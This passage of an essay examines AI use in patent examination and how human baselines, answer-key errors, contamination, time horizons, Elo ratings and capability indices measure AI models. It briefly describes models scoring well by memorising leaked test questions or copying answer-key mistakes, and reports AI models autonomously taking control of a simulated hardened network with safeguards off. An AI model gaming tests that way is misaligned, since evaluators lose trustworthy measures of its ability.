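The guidance on inventorship leaves obviousness open, though the two are connected. An inventor must have an idea so definite that "only ordinary skill would be necessary to reduce the invention to practice" (quoted in Mondaq's *USPTO Issues New Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship, Rescinding Its 2024 Guidance*). If ordinary skill includes a powerful AI system, a vaguer idea might be definite enough, because the system could fill in the rest. But the same system would make the finished invention more likely to be obvious. An applicant would therefore want the skilled person to be very capable when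 proving inventorship, but much less capable when defending the patent against a claim of obviousness.

The guidance also makes Abbott's proposal harder to carry out. The proposal requires the patent office to count how many inventions in each field come from machines, but applicants now have no reason to report a machine's role and examiners have no reason to ask about it.

### Can examiners set AI aside?

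IPWatchdog reports that patent examiners have had an AI tool for finding similar documents since at least 2022, and Perritt cites a news report that they had used one AI tool 850,000 times by mid-2025. Snell & Wilmer reported in May 2026 that examiners could not yet use generative AI for official examination, though the patent office had given supervisors a tool to test. The planned versions would suggest combinations of documents and draft the reasons why an invention is obvious.

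According to Messinger's *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool*, officials confirmed that the USPTO's contracts for generative AI tools require developers to use a conventional skilled person as the standard, not one with a wide-ranging AI tool. Examiners may therefore soon use AI to decide what would have been obvious to a skilled person without such a tool.

This is less contradictory for searching than for judging. If an AI tool finds a refinery paper that an examiner would have missed, the examiner has only learned of something the skilled person was already presumed to know. With the ammonia patent, though, the examiner has to decide whether a chemist would have consulted it, after just reading it at the top of a list next to an application that shows how useful it is. People are bad at ignoring what they know. Abbott cites experiments by Gregory Mandel on how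 hindsight distorts decisions about obviousness, and a good search tool finds more documents that examiners could misjudge in this way.

So far the tools may not be good enough for this to matter much. In October 2025 the office began a pilot program that sent applicants up to ten documents from an automated AI search. One attorney told IPWatchdog that three of the ten were "at best tangentially relevant" and that the rest were far from relevant. By April 16, 2026, the office had granted 76 of the 169 petitions to join, although the program had room for 3,200. The program has since closed, according to OBWB's *AI Use at the USPTO*. One attorney's complaint is weak evidence about quality, but the low participation suggests that few applicants expected much from the search.

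As AI tools improve, patent examination will need better checks on their use. The office could require an examiner to explain in writing why an ordinary chemist would have consulted the ammonia patent, without citing the tool's ranking. If the ranking is the only reason, the document isn't analogous under the conventional test. The office already plans to make every AI suggestion traceable to specific sources. That will help people verify that a document exists and that the tool's description of it is accurate, but it won't show that anyone would have combined the document with another.

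Telling a language model to assume a conventional skilled person doesn't remove what the model knows. Perritt's radio and pet drone examples show that such systems can reject an absurd combination, but it is harder to know whether they would reject a plausible one from a moderately distant field. Snell & Wilmer's list of measures for the planned trials includes time saved, the clarity of examiners' first decisions, later rounds of argument and examiners' satisfaction. All of these could improve while the standard rose unnoticed.

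The office could look for such a rise by running the tool on old applications. Suppose examiners refused 300 of 1,000 applications for obviousness without AI and refuse 400 of them with the tool. Whether the extra 100 refusals are improvements or mistakes depends on the documents they rest on. If 70 rest on papers from the inventor's own field, the tool has corrected oversights. If the other 30 rest on documents like the ammonia patent, examiners have raised the skilled person's ability in those cases without any court or official deciding to.

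The conventional skilled person will also become outdated if examiners assume that person works without AI. Once most refinery chemists use AI to choose additives, a chemist who doesn't is below the ordinary level, and examiners who use that chemist as the standard will grant patents too easily. Courts could later cancel those patents. A judge in the 2030s might have to work out which tools an ordinary chemist used in 2026, and applicants don't currently have to record this.

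## Human baselines in AI benchmarks

A human baseline is the score real people get on a test also given to an AI model. It is more concrete than the skilled person a patent examiner has to imagine or a juror's idea of a prudent driver, because researchers can recruit the people they compare the model with. But researchers still have to decide whom to recruit, how long to give them and how to combine their answers, and any of these decisions can change whether the model counts as superhuman.

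### Recruiting the reference human

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 puzzle games whose rules players must work out without instructions. Its maker, the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, each person received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game completed. They got one attempt at each game and the same information as the AI systems. The organizers never mentioned AI to them.

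A single attempt tests how quickly people learn, and the bonus gives them a reason to try. But a player trying to earn the most in 90 minutes should give up on a hard game and look for an easier one. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised this objection to the previous version of the test, which paid people in a similar way.

The foundation dropped or revised games that people found too hard and kept only those that at least two people had beaten. It can therefore say that humans can solve all of them, but its figures for the 25 public games add up to only 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42 percent.

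A system's score also depends on how many actions it needs on each level compared with a human. The foundation first used the second-best player for this comparison, who might have made a lucky choice early on, and later switched to the median player. Scores rose by only half a percentage point, but a system can now reach 100 percent by matching a typical player rather than one of the best.

Members of the public would make a poor baseline for FrontierMath because its problems typically take a specialist several hours. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition that the research group held at MIT in 2025 to establish a human baseline. About 40 exceptional students and experts worked in eight teams and had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. They could use the internet but not generative AI. The winning team got $1,000, and people outside the top three teams got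 $150.

OpenAI's o4-mini, then a leading model, solved five problems, or 22 percent, while the average team solved 19 percent. A different setup might have reversed this narrow result. No team had experts in all four advanced subjects, and people might have solved many more problems with extra time. The model took only 5 to 20 minutes per problem.

### One test, four verdicts

*AstroAlertBench* (2026) tests how well AI models sort astronomical alerts, which flag changes in the sky, into five classes. Five experts and a range of AI models classified the same 15 alerts. Several leading models scored about 40 percent, or six of the 15. The table compares such a model with four reference humans. No members of the public took the test, so the first row is based on the assumption that they would guess.

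| Reference human | Alerts right out of 15 | Score | Model with six right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained person, guessing | 3 | 20% | 20 points ahead |
| Committee of five experts | 4 | 27% | 13 points ahead |
| Average expert | 4.6 | 31% | 9 points ahead |
| Best expert | 7 | 47% | 7 points behind |

The committee did worse than its average member because its answer counted only if at least three of the five experts agreed, and on hard alerts they rarely did.

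The best model got eight alerts right, one more than the best expert, which is weak evidence that the model is better. The expert's score may also be partly luck. If all five experts were equally good, with a 31 percent chance of getting each alert right, at least one would get seven or more right about 54 percent of the time. The top human score also depends on who takes part. The best human in *MANBench* (2025), a test of understanding images and text, was a 21-year-old student with experience of programming contests.

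In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose testing a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, then reporting the percentage a model outperforms. They avoid relying on the top human score because its uncertainty is hard to estimate. Their method gives a fuller picture than a single human score and suits general abilities such as memory or attention. It wouldn't help much with classifying telescope alerts, because almost nobody in such a sample could do it.

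The rule for combining experts' votes can also determine whether the experts or the AI score higher. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), experts and AI models judged management research. The experts' majority answer was right 41.6 percent of the time, compared with 38.8 percent for the best general-purpose model. But the experts' figure covers only the 89 of 120 articles on which one answer got the most votes. If the 31 ties count as wrong, the experts' score falls to 37 out of 120, or 31 percent, which is below the model's.

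Under a more generous rule, a group gets credit for a problem if any member solves it. By that rule, the eight FrontierMath teams together solved 35 percent of the problems, compared with 22 percent for o4-mini. However, the teams had eight chances at each problem, while the model had one. Models also score higher when repeated attempts are counted this way. According to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, GPT-5 solved 29 percent of a larger set of problems in one run and 43 percent in at least one of eight.

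The leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the puzzle games, lists a human panel at 100 percent, which means that at least two people solved each task within two attempts (ARC Prize, 2025). The average tester solved an estimated 53 percent at most, according to the LessWrong post, whose author knew of nobody who had solved every task. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 85 percent, far above the average tester but below the panel.

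Requiring two successes also lets through some tasks that few people can solve. If only one person in nine can solve a task, there is a 26 percent chance that at least two of nine testers will solve it. On the older ARC-AGI-1, the leaderboard's human score of 98 percent comes from one person. *H-ARC* (LeGris and Vong, 2024) tested 1,729 people and found an average score of 64 percent on the benchmark's public evaluation tasks.

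### What published baselines leave out

Readers often can't tell which of these humans a model has beaten. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score but not the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

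Kang and colleagues then tested 100 people online, using 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks and offering two possible answers to each. People were right 67 percent of the time when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81 percent of the time when they read the question first and could look at the image for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse, but only six beat the people who had unlimited time.

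The longer viewing time makes the comparison fairer, because models also get the question together with the image. But it still doesn't measure the best that people can do, because participants couldn't zoom in. On V\*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, they scored only 61 percent, compared with the published human score of 99 percent. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people zoom on such tests, or labeling the human score as limited by the display.

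In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines using a checklist they based on research on measurement. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to reliably measure differences between people and models.

Their framework covers the design, execution and reporting of a baseline. ARC Prize's choice of the median player would fall under design and its $5 bonus under execution, while an unstated time limit is a failure of reporting. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a badly reported baseline may still be accurate, but nobody else can repeat it to check.

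### Superhuman claims in 2023 and now

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi et al., 2023) examines claims of superhuman performance on SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tests. The best systems outscored people on six of them. But on nearly all of the tests, systems answered every question while people answered only a sample, in one case 3 percent of the total. The human participants' pay, where known, ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. Some tests scored the majority answer of five people, while another averaged individual scores. The paper concludes that the claims were not adequately grounded, but adds that the evidence didn't show people were still better, either.

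Their conclusion concerned specialized systems trained for each test. ChatGPT was new then and did worse than people on several of the same tests. Models have since become far stronger, and some researchers now test people more carefully. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, six models beat people who had unlimited viewing time, and the models and people answered the same questions with the same options. The AI-assisted counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture needs no human baseline, because anyone can check it and mathematicians had long failed to find one.

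People remain far ahead on some tasks. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), three people averaged 96 percent on visual tasks such as counting the regions in a picture, while the best of six leading models scored 11 percent. Three people are too few to measure average human ability precisely, but a better sample would hardly close the 85-point gap. If a later model scored 95 percent, researchers would need to test many more people to know whether it had surpassed the human average.

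### When people write the answer key

The people who write benchmark answer keys sometimes make mistakes. One SuperGLUE question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The accompanying passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the answer key marks "yes" as correct, so a careful reader who answers "no" loses a point.

Mistakes like this limit the score that even a perfect model can get. Suppose that each question has two possible answers. The key is right with probability h, the model is right with probability m, and their errors are independent. The model matches the key when both are right, which has probability mh. It also matches when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give, and this has probability (1 − m)(1 − h). Its score is therefore

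mh + (1 − m)(1 − h)

If the key is right 90 percent of the time, the results are:

| Model | True accuracy | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|
| As accurate as the key | 90% | 82% |
| More accurate than the key | 95% | 86% |
| Perfect | 100% | 90% |
| Copies the key, mistakes included | 90% | 100% |

The copying model breaks the assumption of independent errors and gets the highest score. People can benefit in the same way if they share the misconceptions of whoever wrote the key. Suppose the key is wrong on 10 of 100 questions, and a person also gets 10 wrong, giving the same wrong answer as the key on eight of them. That person matches the key on 88 correct answers and eight mistakes, for a score of 96, and appears to beat a perfect model, which scores 90.

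Expert authors make mistakes too. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review of FrontierMath flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The following month, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the set, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. If every error had made the official answer wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 58 percent on the old version, but some errors were probably less serious.

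Before the corrections, GPT-5 had solved no more than 46 percent of the problems in FrontierMath's three lower tiers even after 32 runs, and further runs were adding little. Some of that apparent ceiling may have been due to errors in the answer key rather than the model's ability.

### Certifying a model without knowing the truth

Correcting an answer key requires someone who knows the right answers. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) presents a way to compare a model with the annotators who label the test questions when nobody knows the right answers. The method uses only how often the annotators agree with one another and how often the model agrees with their combined answer, such as a majority vote.

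Agreement among annotators limits how accurate they can be, because people who are usually right must usually agree. Suppose that two annotators are each right 90 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues assume that when one is right, the other is at least as likely to be right as usual. Both are then right on at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of questions, so they agree at least that often. It follows that two equally good annotators who agree on only 81 percent of questions can't be more than 90 percent accurate. For a larger group,

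average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement)

The average includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, which makes the limit looser. Xu and colleagues also calculate a tighter estimate without those terms. The looser limit holds even without the assumption their proof makes about annotators. If you pick two annotators at random, allowing the same one twice, the chance that both are right is the average of a square, which is never less than the square of the average.

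The next step is to find the lowest accuracy the model could have. When the model agrees with the combined answer, either both are right or both have made the same mistake. Xu and colleagues assume that where the combined answer is wrong, the model is more likely to be right than to give any particular wrong answer. The model is then right on at least as many of these questions as it gets wrong by giving the combined answer, so its true accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the combined answer.

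If the annotators can be at most 90 percent accurate and the model matches their combined answer 92 percent of the time, the model beats the average annotator by at least two percentage points. Xu and colleagues applied this method to published results on judging whether a sentence is positive or negative and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Test | Highest possible average for annotators (looser limit) | Tighter estimate | Lowest possible accuracy of the best model | Confidence that the model is better |
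|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, two classes | 96.0% | 93.9% | 97.1% | 62% |
| Sentiment, five classes | 79.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% | Not certified |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 90.4% | 87.9% | 91.9% | 99.99% |

The confidence figures account for the limited number of test questions but assume that the method's other conditions hold. Of these, the assumption about the model is the most likely to fail. A model that copied a 90 percent accurate key would match it every time, and the method would certify the model as 100 percent accurate. With two possible answers, the assumption fails if the model repeats more than half of the key's mistakes.

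Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on pictures of 20 to 40 colored shapes, in which the model had to find the most common color or shape. Both assumptions held, but a computer had generated the pictures along with the correct answers, so the models could not have learned annotators' mistakes.

Language models that learn from human labels do have that chance. Declerck and colleagues describe models that did surprisingly well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, even though they saw only the second sentence. The models relied on habits of the people who wrote the sentences, such as using negative words for contradictions. The 99.99 percent is therefore much less reassuring than it looks, because a similar model could earn a certificate by repeating patterns in the labels.

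Xu and colleagues recommend getting a small number of true answers to check the assumptions. If experts settled 200 questions and found the key wrong on 20 of them, researchers could check whether the model had answered most of those 20 correctly. Even if it had, that would show only that the model beats the average annotator, and it might still do worse than the best annotator or a committee.

### Questions the model has already seen

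Benchmark questions often end up on the internet, where a model can learn them during training. This is called contamination. Suppose people score 80 percent on a test and a model would score 75 percent on questions it had never seen. If the model has memorized 30 percent of the test, it scores 30 + (0.75 × 70) = 82.5 percent and appears to beat people.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and found 13.8 percent of them online with their answers. Memorizing all of those answers would add only 3.5 points to the score of the model in the example, and the model would still score below people. Contamination at that rate could therefore change a close result but not a wide lead. The true rate may be higher, since a web search doesn't cover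 everything in a model's training data.

They also had GPT-4o reword 100 questions and tested six older models on both versions. Accuracy fell by an average of 7 points when the new wording described things indirectly instead of naming them, although another table in the same study gives 11.5. Memorization of the original questions could explain the drop, but some of the new questions may have been harder or less clear. DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, scored only 29 percent on the original questions, close to what guessing would achieve, so the testing itself may also have gone wrong.

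Errors in the answer key can help reveal contamination. If a key is wrong on 10 percent of questions and a model scores 97 percent against it, the model must have reproduced at least 70 percent of the key's errors. That is very unlikely unless the model has seen the key or learned the same misconceptions as the people who wrote it.

Keeping questions private is a more direct protection, and Burnell and colleagues recommend it. FrontierMath is mostly private, but OpenAI funded it and has access to part of it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, in the version before the corrections, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 nonpublic problems in the hardest tier, with their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If an OpenAI model did much better on the 28 than on the 20, that would raise suspicion of contamination, though with so few problems only a large difference would be strong evidence.

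### Reporting without a human baseline

Some tests have no practical human baseline, for instance because too few people are qualified or their time costs too much. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting rules that allow for this in tests of whether an AI model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. Under these rules, a company that uses a human baseline should describe whom it recruited and how it got them to perform, give their scores, and explain how their test differed from the model's. A company without one should explain why a baseline would be inappropriate or infeasible, then provide and explain another point of comparison.

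An earlier model is an easy alternative to a human baseline, since it can take exactly the same test. Comparing the two models would show whether the new one had improved, but not whether it could do a dangerous task that an expert can do.

Another rule may be more useful here. A report should state which results would show that a model has a dangerous capability and which would show that it doesn't. A company could base the threshold between them on what the task requires, such as finding every serious error in a laboratory procedure, without knowing how many errors people find. McCaslin and colleagues also want reports to say whether the company registered in advance what would prove its conclusions wrong. But their rules cover only reporting, so a company could follow them all and still choose a test that is too easy or a threshold that is too high.

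## Measuring systems that exceed the human baseline

Leading models have reached the top of several difficult tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A slightly stronger model and a much stronger one would get about the same scores, and recruiting better people for the human baseline wouldn't help distinguish them. Researchers have also tried measuring such models by how long their tasks take a person, how they compare with other models, what they accomplish, or how well people do when working with them.

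### Task length as a measure

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long humans take to do it, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It usually takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. For attempts of 2, 4 and 16 hours that is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 16, or about 5 hours, so one slow worker has less effect than on an ordinary average. The AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

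chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and k is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and k is 1, the model completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks. Its 80 percent time horizon is one hour.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a model with that horizon doesn't have an even chance on every four-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

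The reference human is also less capable than the word "expert" suggests. METR compares its contractors to new hires, who know the field but not the project. Someone who had worked on the same software for years would probably finish sooner, which would shorten the model's horizon.

In principle, this measure can go well beyond what one person does in a day, because a task can take a month or a year. But a task that no person can complete has no human completion time, so a model that could do everything people can do, and more, would have no measurable horizon.

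### Not enough long tasks

The practical limit arrived much sooner. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the other 26.

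On this suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 to 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought that prediction was much too conservative.

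The interval widens because fitting a curve requires failures as well as successes. Suppose a suite has 31 tasks of 12 hours each, and a model completes 22. With k fixed at 1, its horizon is 12 × 22 ÷ 9, or about 29 hours. But with so few tasks, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 53 to 84 percent, which puts the horizon between 14 and 63 hours. If the model completed all 31, the calculation would give no upper limit.

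In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Another suite, made up of tasks that a model does without writing out its reasoning, has the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon between eight minutes and an hour, a wide range because the model solved nearly every task.

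Near the top of a task suite, the result also depends more on how the analyst fits the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the fitting reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and affected earlier models less. The choice of tasks can matter more. When METR changed its suite in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57 percent.

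*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, examined METR's task times for humans. METR's average leaves out people who failed, so a task that most people failed can look short if one person finished it quickly. Accounting for the failures raised models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the time it takes horizons to double changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

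If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the growth rate would stay the same. The growth rate is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon, though it also depends on the tasks. The January suite, for example, shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

Doubling a model's time horizon isn't always the same improvement, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

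### METR's latest position

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on November 20, 2026, finds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review.

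Timing people on much longer tasks is expensive and slow. Suppose a suite needs 30 tasks that each take a person a month (160 hours), and skilled people cost $100 an hour. Three successful attempts at each task would cost $1.44 million, plus the cost of failed attempts. If horizons doubled every 131 days, the best model's horizon would double before a person could finish a six-month task. METR can avoid this by estimating the times, as it did for most of its long tasks in January, but then the human baseline is a guess about how long somebody would have taken.

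### Chess engines and Elo ratings

Another way to measure a model is to compare it with other models. Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* uses the history of chess to show why this can work where human judgment fails. In 1970, a researcher could have asked grandmasters to grade a chess program's moves, and the method would have worked until the late 1990s, when the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won. A grandmaster who loses every game can't easily tell whether the program is slightly better or far better.

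Chess programs play one another instead, and organizers rank them by Elo rating. A player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

expected score of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

A player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should score 91 percent. After each game, the players' ratings change in proportion to the difference between their actual and expected scores. If the largest possible change is 20 points, the higher-rated player gains about 2 points for a win and loses about 18 for a loss.

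Suppose the human chess champion is rated 2,800, an old engine 3,200 and a new one 3,600. The champion should score 9 percent against the old engine but only 1 percent against the new one. If the new engine were actually rated 3,800, the champion would score 0.3 percent against it, and it would take a very long match to detect the difference. The old engine's score against the new one would fall from 9 percent to 3 percent, which takes far fewer games to detect. A chain of engines, each tested against the one before, can therefore measure a lead that is too large to measure in games against people.

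Manheim says this method showed that chess engines did not become wildly better than the best people until about a decade after Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Only the game itself limits what the method can measure. Two engines that never lost would draw every game against each other and have the same rating, even if one would beat weaker players faster.

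Ratings are less informative when results don't form a consistent ranking. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, the three may have equal ratings, which don't predict who will win any of the games. A larger problem is that most work isn't a contest. Two medical systems that disagree about a scan can't settle it by playing a game, so someone has to know which diagnosis is right. People can vote for the answer they prefer, and the votes can produce Elo ratings, but those ratings measure what persuades the voters.

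### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Models can also be compared through the tests they take, even if no two models take all the same ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this by estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale. The method comes from a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind called *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It uses the same kind of curve as the time horizon:

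expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a hard one has a difficulty of 3, and both have a slope of 1. A model with an ability of 2 scores 88 percent on the easy benchmark and 27 percent on the hard one. A model with an ability of 4 scores 98 percent and 73 percent. If a third model takes only the hard benchmark and also scores 73 percent, its estimated ability is 4, and the researchers can predict that it would score about 98 percent on the easy one. They can do this because other models have taken both benchmarks, which lets them place the two difficulties on the same scale.

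The index can keep rising after individual benchmarks saturate if someone adds harder ones, but it can't measure ability beyond the hardest benchmark. On a 50-question test, a score of 98 percent means one wrong answer. A model that answers every question correctly could have any sufficiently high ability, just as a model that completes every task could have any sufficiently long horizon.

The numbers are also meaningful only relative to each other. Adding 10 to every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty would leave all the predicted scores the same, because the formula uses only the difference between them. An ability of 4 therefore isn't twice an ability of 2. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, unlike the Celsius scale, so a steady rise on one measure may look like a sudden acceleration or a slowdown on another.

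### Putting people on the scale

To give the numbers an external reference point, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research organization, included groups of people in the calculation as if they were models. It took the groups' scores from published studies.

| Group | Estimated ability | Models nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Claude 3 Opus, just above |
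| Domain expert | 2.54 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, equal |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | GPT-5, just below at 2.81 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | |

The ladder looks sensible partly because the lab left out eight of 38 benchmarks. When it included them, the average human ranked above the domain expert. The eight were mostly tests of common sense, which people find easy but earlier models found hard, so ordinary people got credit for solving "difficult" problems. The experts had taken few of these tests, and the ordinary people had taken none of the hardest scientific ones. People who can solve a graduate chemistry problem can normally also answer a simple question about time or space, but a model that solves the chemistry problem may fail the simple question, so one scale can't represent both patterns.

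Most of the groups have only two to four scores each. The top performer's position is based on two scores, one from a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist on a mathematics test and one from the best player on GeoBench. These two people have different skills, and neither score shows how a top chemist or programmer would do. The lab predicted that models would reach the top performer's level around October 2027. That already looks late for mathematics, given that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

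Another way to compare a model with people is to report how many of them it outperforms, as Burnell and colleagues propose for a sample of adults. For rarer abilities, the comparison could extend to the world population. A score of 1 could mean that one person in 10 does as well as the model, a score of 3 one in 1,000, and so on. These scores would be much easier to explain than an ability of 2.54. But there are about 8 billion people, so the scale would end just below 10, at the best person alive. The top levels would also be hard to calibrate, because a random sample of 1,000 people would contain, on average, one person at level 3 and almost certainly nobody at level 6.

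Labels such as "domain expert" may also mislead readers about work. The lab warns that its benchmarks remove the ambiguity and social context of a real job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two models that lead its index.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison using data from inside AI companies. Scores on Epoch AI's index convert to a time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026, at an 80 percent success rate. Naam reports that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own internal work, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. Google's would be about 9 minutes.

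Some of this difference must come from the method. The 26.7 hours is a conversion, not a measurement, and some of the requests at OpenAI may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. But errors in the conversion could more easily explain a factor of two or three than a factor of 133. METR also found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when somebody judges the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check. The horizon and the index both seem to describe tidy tasks well and ordinary work much less well.

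### Proofs that a computer can check

Sometimes an evaluator can check whether a system achieved something without comparing it to people or other models. Mathematics is the clearest case. A proof checker is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. Checking a proof doesn't require the ability to find it, so the program can check a proof that no person or machine could have found before. The same is true of some counterexamples. A reader can confirm the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by calculating the determinant and checking that two different inputs give the same output.

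Such a test has no upper limit on the ability it can detect, but it gives only a pass or a fail. The formal statement must also match what mathematicians meant. If it leaves out a condition, the checker may accept a valid proof of a different statement.

A list of theorems an AI has proved doesn't measure its ability by itself, because someone has to judge how hard each theorem was. The usual evidence of difficulty is that good mathematicians tried for decades and failed. This still compares the AI with people, but with the whole profession over many years rather than a few volunteers in an afternoon.

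In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, objected to using famous problems as a benchmark for AI. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accepts that AI can now solve major problems. It argues that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies' race to solve them harms the field.

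Their objection is a good one against using the number of solved problems to measure progress in mathematics, but it doesn't weaken a proof as evidence of what a system can do. A checker will accept a million-line proof that nobody can follow as readily as a two-page proof that opens up a new subject. Measuring understanding would require testing whether mathematicians could explain the idea afterward and use it on other problems, so the measurement would again depend on people.

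### Breaking into a simulated network

Some cybersecurity outcomes can also be measured without a human baseline, because an intruder either takes control of a network or doesn't. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks to test whether AI models can do this. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models took control of it without human help in every run they completed, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

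This is more convincing than solving a puzzle with a known solution, because the testers hadn't planted a route for the models to find. But the models had their cyber safeguards switched off, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. The test therefore measures what the models can do against a hardened but passive target.

It also went from impossible to saturated within a few model releases. Success rates can't separate the two Astra models, but cost still can. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, so an attacker with $10,000 could afford roughly 60 attempts. A later model that succeeded just as often for $20 would be more dangerous. Cost is useful because it keeps changing after a test saturates and people outside the field understand it. But it depends on the price of computing as well as the model's skill, so reports should also give the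 time or the number of actions.

AISI could also make success rates differ again by having one model defend the network while another attacks it. Defenders would then improve along with attackers, and AISI could compute Elo ratings from the results, as in chess.

### Predicting unseen text

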